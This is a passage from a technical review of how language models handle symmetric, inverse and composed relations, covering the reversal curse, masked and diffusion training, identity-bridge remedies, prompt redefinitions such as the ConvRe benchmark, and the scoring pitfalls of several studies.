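The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed pairs and false alarms, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.72 on both antonyms and hypernyms without examples, while the weakest model scored 0 on both. The stronger models can therefore often tell the two kinds of relation apart. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 0.01 on wholes and parts, and with five examples its antonym and hypernym scores fell to 0.46 and 0.51. The models were tested with reasoning switched off,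 so these results describe their immediate answers. The antonym scores are also based on only 78 pairs, compared with more than 2,300 for hypernyms.

Models' internal vectors also give no evidence of a general bias towards symmetry. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the relation between two words from a model's internal vectors. The vectors reflected the properties of asymmetric relations only moderately well, and those of symmetric relations even less well.

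Models can also make the opposite error and leave out a reversal that holds. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* found both directions for only 23% of sibling triples and 16% of spouse triples in the graph of GPT-4.1's facts, and these were among the most frequent symmetric relations. These omissions don't show that the model rejects the reversals, because the graph came from asking it to list facts about one entity at a time. But a model may omit valid reversals when it lists facts even if it adds invalid ones when it fills in a blank.

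### Scoring both kinds of answer

A test can guard against over-application by scoring true and false conclusions separately. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) does this for words such as "probably" and "might". If someone is probably at a party, they might be there, but the reverse doesn't follow. Each model's score is the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose right answer is "yes" and the other on questions whose right answer is "no". Only 9 of 29 models beat chance on this measure.

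If symmetry were scored the same way, BERT's 98.4% on true reversals would count for nothing beyond its 14.9% on relations that don't reverse.

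## Why can a model know a fact in one direction and miss it in the other?

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this kind of failure and showed that a language model that learns "A is B" from its training text does not automatically learn "B is A".

Most of the evidence suggests that this failure comes from the order in which the training text names the two people, not from the model's failure to learn how "mother" and "son" are related. The relation word can matter too.

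### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues used fictitious facts so that no model could have been trained on them before. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, which means they continued its training on a small set of new texts. Every text put the name before the description for one group of celebrities and after it for another. Each group had 30 facts, with 30 wordings per fact.

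| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. In the opposite order, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, so it wasn't narrowly missing the answer. Adding facts about other celebrities to the training set in both orders, to show that such statements can be reversed, made no difference. However, GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact if it was in the prompt.

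To test facts about real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child for 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. That 33% compares with 100% in the other direction, because the pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already named.

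Berglund and colleagues call this second result tentative because they didn't know what text GPT-4 was trained on. They suspect that the text contained few sentences that mention the parent before the celebrity.

### How newer models do

The gap is smaller in newer models, at least for facts they learned in ordinary training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Every model tested except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse in reverse.

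Models can still fail almost completely to reverse newly taught facts. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a small recent model, on parent-child facts stated in only one direction. It correctly answered at least 99% of questions in that direction and at most 3% in the other. So the smaller gap on well-known facts may only mean that newer models were trained on more of them in both orders.

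*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that on multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. The paper concludes that models know the association in both directions and only fail to recall it.

The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose the question is who composed "Abyssal Melodies", and Uriah Hawthorne is one of four options. A model that has learned only to go from names to descriptions can answer without going from the description to the name, by recalling what each of the four people did and picking the one that matches.

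Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found signs that models recall facts by starting from names. They taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct facts with the name first, then gave it descriptions and asked for the names. It scored 2.7% on open questions but 78.3% on multiple choice, where guessing gives 25%. When the facts were taught with the description first, it scored 86.1% on open questions and 31.4% on multiple choice. When other models were asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact usually began with a name. If models start from the names in the options, facts they can reach only from the description help them little.

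A yes/no question such as "Is Tom Cruise the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer?" contains both names, so a model may answer yes even if it can't name Tom Cruise when given only his mother's name.

### Two changes in one question

An inverse test can change two things at once, the relation word and the order of the entities. Suppose the training text says "Adam is the father of Ben". There are four ways to ask about this fact:

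| | Same order: Adam given, Ben wanted | Opposite order: Ben given, Adam wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Adam is the father of whom? | Who is the father of Ben? |
| Inverse word | Who is the son of Adam? | Ben is the son of whom? |

The questions in the left column are forward queries because they follow the order of the training text, and those in the right column are reverse queries. "Who is the son of Adam?" is a forward query even though answering it requires the inversion rule. "Who is the father of Ben?" is a reverse query, but it needs no rule because it uses the same relation as the stored fact.

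Berglund and colleagues' two experiments test different changes. The question about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" keeps the relation word and changes only the order. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son changes the order and also the relation word, from "mother" to "son", if GPT-4 learned the fact from sentences such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

In RotatE, a fact is equally accessible from either entity, because the model can rotate the head's embedding forward to find the tail or rotate the tail's back to find the head.

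### Changing only the order

Zhu and colleagues tested all four cells with small GPT-style models that they trained from scratch on invented facts. Each training graph used seven sentences to link three people and give their jobs. Two sentences stated an inverse pair, such as father and son, and two stated a symmetric relation, such as friendship, in both directions. They also made 500 test graphs that gave each relation in one direction only. For example, the model might see that Adam is the father of Ben, but never that Ben is the son of Adam.

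With the best settings, the models correctly answered over 95% of forward questions that used the inverse word, such as "Who is the son of Adam?". They did equally well on the matching questions about symmetric relations. Accuracy was far lower when the models were given Ben and had to name Adam, and about equally low for symmetric and inverse relations.

Symmetric relations provide the strongest evidence. If Adam is Ben's friend, the question "Who is the friend of Ben?" uses the same relation word, so a model that fails it can't be failing because it doesn't know an inverse. At least in these models, the order alone is enough to cause the failure.

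Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the models had learned what the inverse words mean. The 95% is weaker evidence for this. In a test graph, each person who comes first in a sentence about a relationship is paired with only one other person. Adam, for example, is only ever followed by Ben, so a model could ignore the word "son", answer "Ben", and be right every time. Some people in the training graphs have two relationships, so learning the relation words would help the model there, but these test questions can't show whether it learned them.

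A useful negative control would check that a model that answers "Ben" to "Who is the son of Adam?" does not give the same answer to "Who is the father of Adam?". Kassner and colleagues found that BERT made this kind of mistake with inverse relations.

Another experiment was meant to show that training on both orders removes the gap, but it provides little evidence about reversal because its forward and reverse questions both gave the person and asked for the job. The questions took the forms "Adam's job is what?" and "What is the job of Adam?". The training texts about jobs used both orders, as in "chef is the job of Adam" and "Adam works as a chef", and the models did almost equally well on both types of question. A model that could only go from people to jobs would also do equally well on both.

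### How much evidence the rule needs

Zhu and colleagues also put the premise in the prompt, with new names, to test whether the model knew the rule rather than remembered particular people. The model had to complete texts such as "Adam is the father of Ben. Ben is the son of". Accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training graphs, then rose sharply, reaching 95% for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones at 10,000 graphs. When the test was a question instead of an unfinished sentence, accuracy began to rise only after 20,000 graphs.

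Varied wording also mattered. The models that reached 95% had read each graph in ten differently worded paragraphs. With one paragraph per graph, accuracy was 13.5% for inverse relations and 18.7% for symmetric ones. But more wordings did not make up for too few graphs, since accuracy with only 2,000 graphs stayed at zero even with 100 paragraphs for each.

When the premise was in the training text instead, the same models' accuracy on "Who is the son of Adam?" fell as the training set grew, to below 5% at 200,000 graphs. A larger training set contains more names to memorise, and models with more layers did better. A model can therefore complete the pattern for people introduced in the prompt but fail to do so for people from its training text.

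GPT-2 small, already trained on ordinary text, showed a similar jump. It scored 6% on inverse relations before any training on the invented graphs, 38% after 30,000 graphs and 99% after 50,000. Zhu and colleagues did not compare forward and reverse questions in this model, so their finding about order applies only to the models they trained from scratch.

The researchers tested composition in the same way. Given that Adam is the father of Ben and Ben is the father of Carl, the model had to infer that Adam is Carl's grandfather. Accuracy was near zero with 50,000 training graphs and 47.6% with 100,000. They see this as the same kind of sudden learning, but with a higher threshold and a lower final score.

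These scores may overstate what the models learned. In the father-and-son prompt, Adam is the only person named besides Ben, so a model that copies the other name is always right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching could solve some of the items. The problem may be worse for composition. If the prompt ends with "Adam is the grandfather of", picking one of the other two names at random would be right half the time, so the 47.6% score is no better than chance.

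### What masking changes

A model trained to predict the next word learns from "Adam is the father of Ben" to produce "Ben" after "Adam". It also learns to produce "Adam" at the start of a sentence, but it predicts that word before seeing "Ben", so it doesn't learn to get from Ben to Adam.

Early evidence for this explanation came from GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned two sizes of GLM on sentences about Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities that put the name first. The two models scored 88% and 74% on reverse questions when trained to fill in blanks, and 0% when trained to predict the next word.

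Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined which part of the blank-filling helps a model recall a fact in reverse. In their simplest test, a fact has the form "A > B" and its reverse is "B < A". A model trained from scratch saw most facts in both forms, which taught it that the two relations are inverses, but it saw 200 test facts only as "A > B". It then had to complete "B <" for those 200 facts.

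They compared ordinary next-word training with two alternatives. One was masked training, as in BERT. The other kept the left-to-right design but put a copy of the sentence with blanks in front of the full sentence, so that the model could use later words to predict earlier ones. Ordinary training scored near zero in reverse. The table gives the reverse accuracy of the alternatives:

| Facts | Masked training | Left-to-right with a masked copy | Either method, A never masked |
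|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last two rows, the masked model is BERT-Large and the left-to-right model is Gemma-3 4B, so the difference between those columns reflects more than the training method.

The last column shows that a model doesn't learn to produce a name just from having it as context. When the training never hid A, the model never had to produce A from B, and it failed every reverse question, although both entities appeared in every sentence. The same happened in the forward direction. A masked model that always had B in its input but never had to predict it scored 0% on "A >", even though it was trained on that sequence.

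### One stored fact or two?

If masked training made a model store each fact once, in a form it could use in either direction, its internal states for "A >" and "B <" should resemble each other more than those for unrelated facts do. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of this. In both kinds of model, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, like the fixed steps that TransE uses for relations. They subtracted the state for each reverse fact from the state for the forward fact, and trained a simple classifier to tell these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same A.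 They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

The distances are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the researchers measured each state just before the model answered. The model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so the states should differ even if both answers come from a single record. The classifier can only detect a simple linear step, and Coda-Forno and colleagues don't rule out a more complicated mapping.

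This picture is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' claim that the meaning of the relation is intact. A phone book lists numbers under names, so a reader who understands that a number belongs to a person still can't look up who has a given number. Similarly, a model may know the rule for reversing a relation but can't apply it if it can't retrieve the fact from the question.

To complete "B <" correctly, a model also needs both kinds of knowledge. It needs a route from B to A, and it needs to know that "<" reverses ">", because it never saw the test facts with "<". The masked model scored 100% on abstract symbols, so it had both. It had also learned more than a link between the two entities, because it never completed "B >" with A, which would have been false. Kassner and colleagues' BERT, by contrast, reversed relations whether or not they were symmetric. Coda-Forno and colleagues' control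 is therefore better evidence than Zhu and colleagues' forward questions that a model can learn an inverse relation, although the facts in it were strings of three symbols.

### Why the blank can change sides

This explanation is still incomplete. Masked training on "A is B" includes the blank "___ is B", but the test question is "B is ___", with the blank on the other side. Jeon and colleagues ask why learning to fill the first blank should help a model fill the second.

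The analysis uses a model with a single layer. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the other words when it makes a prediction. Let α be the share of attention that the blank gives to B, and let Y(A, B) be the support that a visible B gives to the answer A. B's contribution to the score for A is then α × Y(A, B).

Filling the blank in "___ is B" raises Y(A, B). The blank is in a different position in "B is ___", which changes α but not Y(A, B). The model can therefore use the same stored support to answer the reverse question, as long as the blank still attends to B. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two positions are positively correlated under certain assumptions about the model's vectors.

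Next-word training on "A is B" instead raises Y(B, A), the support that a visible A gives to B. B isn't yet in the text when the model predicts it, so training on this prediction doesn't change any entry that starts from B. In a version with two words, Jeon and colleagues prove that the probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while that of the reverse answer stays at 1 divided by the size of the vocabulary, or 0.002% for a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

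The theory predicts that less support carries over to the reverse direction when a model adds position to the word's own vector, because the support then depends on where the word appears. If position affects only attention, Y(A, B) is the same on both sides of the sentence. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of ten symbols, always in the same order, with three kinds of position encoding. All scored at least 98% in the trained direction. In reverse, the model that added position to the word's vector scored 11.5%, and the two that used position only in attention scored 43.1% and 99.8%.

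Neither these sequences nor the theory includes relation words. In the one-layer model, B supports A whatever relation the sentence states between them. A model that worked only this way would learn from "Ruth is a parent of Lena" to complete "Lena is a parent of" with "Ruth". Jeon and colleagues say that they don't explain how a model learns an inverse relation, or when this reuse leads it to reverse facts that it shouldn't.

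### Diffusion models and the relation word

Diffusion language models use masking to generate text, starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Zhu and colleagues trained a small one on their invented graphs, and it answered forward and reverse questions about relationships almost equally well, scoring about 4% higher on the reverse questions on average. They treat this as a qualitative result, because their diffusion training was still immature.

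Large diffusion models also do better than left-to-right ones at recalling facts in reverse. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on facts in one direction. After learning to go from parents to children, it scored 48.3% in reverse. On a set of Wikidata facts, it scored 81.5%, while the left-to-right models scored under 3%.

But in *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that LLaDA's success depends heavily on how the question changes. They trained it on statements such as "A's parent is B" and questions such as "A's parent is whom?", then asked about the same facts in four ways. They did the same for companies and their chief executives.

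| Word | Order | Parents | Accuracy | Companies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Who is A's parent? | 92.0% | Who is A's CEO? | 83.7% |
| Changed | Same | Whose child is A? | 24.5% | Whose company is A? | 77.8% |
| Same | Changed | Whose parent is B? | 24.9% | What is B CEO of? | 0.4% |
| Changed | Changed | Who is B's child? | 46.7% | What is B's company? | 0.3% |

For companies, the order made nearly all the difference, as Zhu and colleagues' account predicts, even though this is a diffusion model. For families, changing only the relation word hurt performance as much as changing only the order. This may be because companies and people are different types of entity. The model can answer any question about a company with the person it has learned to associate with that company, without using the relation word, but the word matters more when both entities are people.

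Oddly, changing both the word and the order did less harm than changing either one, perhaps because of sentence form. "Who is B's child?" has the same grammatical form as "Who is A's parent?", while the other two questions begin with "whose". He and colleagues also trained LLaDA on each of the other three family questions. In three of the four cases, the model scored best on the untrained question that had the same form as the trained one. A full test would have to vary the form separately from the word and the order.

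The training may also have undone some of the benefit of masking. LLaDA was trained on the statements three times with random blanks, then on the questions 50 times with blanks only in the answer. The second stage therefore trained it to produce B from A, never A from B. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that this would strengthen only one direction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between a reverse prediction that a model's design allows and one that a question can trigger.

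DiffER, a remedy from He and colleagues, hides whole names instead of parts of them, adds 200 facts stated in both orders, and adds 200 exercises in which the model fills in the inverse relation word. It raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8% and on "Whose parent is B?" from 24.9% to 26.3%. The 200 reversed facts come from the same 1,513 facts the model learned for the test, so it may have memorised some of these answers. Accuracy on the question it had practised rose more, from 92.0% to 97.8%.

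### A remedy for left-to-right models

The most direct remedy is to add reversed sentences to the training text. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that this can work but may distort the statistics of the language or require someone to write the paraphrases. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, propose adding sentences that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

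It isn't obvious why this should help, since the sentence says nothing about Alice's husband, Bob. The explanation relies on a tendency of the training process. Many settings of a model's weights fit the same data, and in the one-layer model that Ma and colleagues study, training tends towards the setting with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. A simplified example with one couple shows the effect. Each number is the strength of the link from a given name to an answer:

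| | Alice given | Bob given |
|---|---|---|
| Answer Alice | 2 | x |
| Answer Bob | 1 | 2 |

The 1 represents the fact that Alice's husband is Bob. The 2s come from the sentences that link each name to itself, and x is the reverse link, which the training data do not contain. The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is √(S + 2|D|), where S is the sum of the squared entries and D is the determinant, which is 4 − x here. If x = 0, the norm is √(9 + 8), or about 4.12. The norm is smallest at x = 1, where it is √(10 + 6) = 4 and the reverse link is as strong as the forward one. Without the self-links, the 2s become zeros and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when there is no reverse link.

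The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". It therefore explains how a model that knows the inverse relation could reach the reversed fact, but not how the model learns that relation.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. Plain sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" never led it to answer the reverse questions correctly. Reverse accuracy rose from zero to about 50% when the training data combined a longer version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact.

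As Ma and colleagues say, such sentences add no information about how the people are related, but the longer version does demonstrate the inversion rule by showing that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". It also requires the model to produce "Alice" as an answer, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found to be necessary in their masked models.

The model also learned from these sentences to answer "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob". This error appeared within a few training steps, well before the model learned any reversals, and never disappeared completely.

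The length of the names mattered even more. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. When Ma and colleagues replaced the names with single-token numbers, reverse accuracy reached nearly 100%. It was about 50% with two-token names, such as Sophia, and 10% with three-token names, such as Catalina. A possible reason is the conjecture in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that models fail to form one consistent representation of each entity and to keep it separate from others. Spreading a name over several tokens would make both harder, and a full name such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer is longer than any that Ma and colleagues tried.

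## Can models read the direction of a relation stated in the prompt?

Models that can't recall a trained fact in reverse can usually reverse the same fact when it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues confirmed this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the fictitious celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. After fine-tuning on the facts, the model almost never preferred the right name for a description, but it almost always did when the facts were in its prompt.

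That test doesn't require a model to read the direction of a relation, because only one name appears beside each description. In a second test that does require it, the model read nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Putting the facts in the prompt still helped, but by a smaller margin.

Very small models can fail even when the prompt states only one sentence, as GPT-2 small did before Zhu and colleagues trained it further. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes the typical error in models of that size. Given "The son of Michael is John" followed by "The father of John is", they tend to repeat "John".

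### Redefining "has part"

In *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether larger models read a relation's direction or just assume it. Their benchmark, ConvRe, contains 1,240 triples and 17 relations, such as "has part", "parent of" and "owned by", from completion datasets that include FB15k-237 and WN18RR. All the relations are asymmetric, and they left out relations such as "native language", where the entity types reveal the direction.

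Each prompt defines a relation in either its usual sense or the reverse. In one reversed item, (x, has part, y) means that y has a part called x. The model then sees the query (?, has part, hilt) and chooses between two translations:

- **A:** an entity that has a part called hilt
- **B:** an entity that hilt contains

The hilt is in the y position, so under this definition it is the whole and the missing entity is its part. The right answer is B, although in real life a hilt is part of a sword.

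The wording makes the item harder because option A repeats the phrase "has a part called" from the definition, so a model that matches phrases will choose it. An easier version words option B as "an entity that is a part of hilt", which shares the word "part" with the definition. Comparing the two versions shows how much a model relies on matching wording.

In a second task, the model converts text to a triple. Asked for an entity that has a part called hilt, it must choose between (?, has part, hilt) and (hilt, has part, ?). The second is correct under the reversed definition.

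The table gives accuracy in percent, without worked examples. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Triple to text, usual definition | Reversed, easier wording | Reversed, harder wording | Text to triple, usual definition | Text to triple, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 50.6 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.5 | 59.0 | 15.6 | 60.7 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 16.4 | 93.6 | 17.1 |
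| Flan-T5 Small | 51.8 | 51.9 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 79.4 | 36.6 | 20.7 | 97.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 65.7 | 36.8 | 52.3 | 87.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude 1 | 89.7 | 51.4 | 37.3 | 82.3 | 56.6 |

Qi and colleagues found that larger models tended to do worse on reversed definitions. The two Claude models were a partial exception, since the larger one did much better on the text-to-triple task.

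The smallest models scored higher only because they were guessing, whichever definition the prompt gave. GPT-4's 16.4% is far below chance, so it must have been choosing the wrong option systematically. A model that ignored the definition and always used the familiar meaning would be wrong on reversed items whenever it was right on ordinary ones. Flan-T5 XXL came close to this on the text-to-triple task. It scored 97.8% with the usual definitions, so this pattern would give 2.2% with reversed ones, and its actual score was 4.8%.

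### Inverses or familiar meanings?

GPT-4 made mistakes when the prompt gave a familiar phrase the opposite meaning. These results don't show that it confused wholes with parts, because with the usual definition it got 98.7% of the triple-to-text items right, and 93.5% when the right option no longer repeated the definition's wording.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones when a prompt redefines a term, even without an inverse relation. In a task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The smallest model in every family scored above chance, but in more than half of the families the largest model scored at or below chance. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) also found that larger models did worse when prompts changed the values of physical constants and units.

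In a control that helps separate the two explanations, Qi and colleagues replaced the relation's name with "relation R", which has no familiar meaning to override. GPT-4's accuracy on reversed definitions rose to 56.1% with the easier wording and 43.9% with the harder one. Both scores are close to guessing and far below the 98.5% that GPT-4 achieved when R had the usual direction, which suggests that the familiar name was not the whole problem.

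One possible reason is that triples conventionally put the subject first, so a reversed R departs from that convention even without a familiar name. In the harder version, the wrong option also repeats the definition's wording. ConvRe therefore measures a mixture of overriding a familiar meaning, tracking two positions and rejecting a wrong option whose wording matches the definition.

With three worked examples alone, GPT-4 scored 22.9% on the harder triple-to-text items. Adding a reminder to watch the order of the entities and an instruction to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy to 93.0%, on a subset of 328 triples. The same help brought it to only 52.7% on text-to-triple items.

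### Newer models

The strongest models no longer have much trouble overriding a familiar meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) reused 1,244 redefinition items from *Inverse Scaling*. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. When the redefinitions were removed, both GPT models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so their earlier answers depended on the redefinitions.

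Later text can still undo a redefinition in a smaller model. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". The model then tended to use "letter" where "mouse" would normally go. One later sentence using "mouse" in its ordinary sense reversed this preference.

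Neither study tests direction, but *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) does, using nine sets of spatial and temporal relations. The prompt defines a set, and the model has to work out the relation of y to x from the relation of x to y. Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models and ran the newest, GPT-5.2, at two levels of reasoning effort.

In the simplest set of relations between regions, 31 of the 33 runs answered all five reversal questions correctly. In a set of eight relations, which distinguishes regions that touch from regions that don't, 25 runs answered every question correctly. Four of these eight relations are symmetric, so a model that always changed the relation, or never did, would get half the questions wrong.

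Only 9 runs were perfect on another set of eight relations, although these correspond closely to the previous eight and reverse in the same way. The main difference is that the prompt defines them with matrices that record which parts of the two regions intersect. So how well the models did depended heavily on how the prompt described the relations.

Only 9 runs were also perfect on a set of 22 relations, partly because that set is longer. A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, has a 77% chance of getting all five questions right and a 32% chance of getting all 22 right.

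Cohn and Blackwell also tested whether o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, was relying on familiar names. Replacing the names with invented words generally made little difference. When they swapped the names within the first set of eight, o1 still got 80% of all the questions right, including those on composition.

However, the swap does not test whether a model can reverse a relation. It exchanged the name for "inside y and touching its edge" with the name for "containing y without touching its edge", and also exchanged the names of the other two containment relations. Each name therefore kept its inverse, and the symmetric relations only traded names with each other. A model that ignored the new definitions and recalled the usual answers would get all eight reversal questions right.

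Models can also misread the direction of a relation they have just written. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, studied models that describe an image before answering a question about it. After correctly writing, for example, that a circle is in front of a square, open models gave the wrong answer to 2.4% of questions that restated the relation, but to 29.5% of converse questions, such as whether the square is behind the circle. Writing a description first did not lower the accuracy of the six frontier models in the study.

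### Direction in ordinary sentences

The most direct test on ordinary sentences covers only small models. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, gave 5,457 sentences with 27 inverse relation labels to five open models with at most about 8 billion parameters each. The sentences came from FewRel and TekGen, two collections linked to Wikidata.

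One test sentence mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage. The model has to name the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, choosing from "child", "father" and an unrelated label, "followed by". In a second question, it has to name the relation from Niels Bohr to Aage, with the same sentence and options. The study's terms for these directions are head-to-tail and tail-to-head. Some prompts also include Wikidata's descriptions of the labels.

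The table gives macro-F1 scores on FewRel with the original names, in percent.

| Model | Head-to-tail, no descriptions | Tail-to-head, no descriptions | Head-to-tail, with descriptions | Tail-to-head, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7 | 52.9 | 32.0 | 67.5 |
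| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 48.5 |

Llama's 43-point gap without descriptions could reflect a strong effect of direction or a preference for certain labels, as in Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka's test. The study scores the directions separately, so it doesn't show how often a model got both right for the same sentence. On TekGen, Llama scored 21.1% and 36.8% in the two directions, and across all five models the directions did not differ significantly.

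### Why the scores can fall below chance

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and R is recall, the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 therefore differs from the share of right answers, which is a third when guessing among three options.

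Suppose a label is right for 50 questions and appears as a wrong option in 500 others. A model that guesses will choose it correctly about 17 times and wrongly about 167 times, which gives an F1 of 14%. A label that is never right in one direction, but that the model sometimes chooses, has an F1 of zero. If half the labels had an F1 of zero, the average F1 would be half that of the remaining labels.

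The study's figures suggest the averaging affects the scores. On TekGen, the head-to-tail macro-F1 scores with original names average about 25% across models and prompts. When Efeoglu and Paschke scored each pair of inverse relations separately for their significance tests, the average was 56.4%. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because it covers 16 pairs of relations, only 12 of which have any sentences.

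Averaging is unlikely to explain scores of 1% to 3%. Efeoglu and Paschke don't report how they scored replies that were not clearly A, B or C. If they counted these as errors, a model that could identify the direction but answered in the wrong format could score close to zero. This might explain why descriptions raised Qwen2.5's score from 2.7% to 69.6% on the same sentences.

The low scores may also be due to a conflict between the answer key and the Wikidata descriptions that accompany the options. For the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, the key gives "child", as in "Aage is a child of Niels Bohr". But Wikidata describes "child" as a relation from parent to child, which would make "father" the right answer. A model that followed the description would get both directions wrong. This can't be the main cause of the low scores, however, since adding the descriptions raised eight of the ten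 FewRel scores.

### Invented and masked names

A model may have learned in training that Aage was Niels Bohr's son, so Efeoglu and Paschke repeated the test with the names changed. In one version, a program replaced names with invented ones, turning Niels Bohr into Devin Rodriguez. It left some names unchanged, including Aage, and the researchers did not count how many. The other version replaced every name with XXX or YYY.

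Llama's gap on FewRel hardly changed. Without descriptions, it scored 25.5% head-to-tail and 68.9% tail-to-head with invented names, and 20.7% and 63.7% with masked names, so knowledge of the people in the sentences can't explain most of the gap.

Qwen2.5 was much more sensitive to changes in names. With descriptions, its tail-to-head score fell from 69.6% to 14.4% when names were replaced with invented ones, but only to 53.4% when they were masked. If the model had relied on recognising the people, masking should have lowered the score at least as much, because it removes every name. The invented names may instead have damaged some sentences. Efeoglu and Paschke point out that changing a name can affect relations such as "father" and "mother", which depend on a person's gender.

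## Do a model's answers agree when two facts are combined?

A language model may correctly answer that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that Spielberg was born in 1946, yet give a different year when asked when the director of *Jaws* was born. The three answers can't all be true, because a person has only one birth year. Researchers test for this inconsistency by asking the two single-step questions and then a two-step question that leaves out the entity connecting them, which they call the bridge entity (here, Spielberg).

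To answer "When was the director of *Jaws* born?", a model only has to follow the two relations stated in the question, in turn. "Who is Tom's grandparent?" doesn't mention the parent relation, so the model also needs the composition rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

How well models combine facts depends on whether the facts are in the prompt or must be recalled, and on whether the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared prompted and recalled facts with reasoning switched off. They took chains of one to six steps from Wikidata, using 30 relations that have a single right answer. For the in-context version, the prompt stated the facts under invented names and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. For the recall version, they tested a model on a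 chain only if it had correctly answered the question for each step on its own.

Three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 100% of two-step questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% from memory. On four-step questions, none of them got more than 12% right from memory, while Kimi still got 81% right when the facts were in the prompt.

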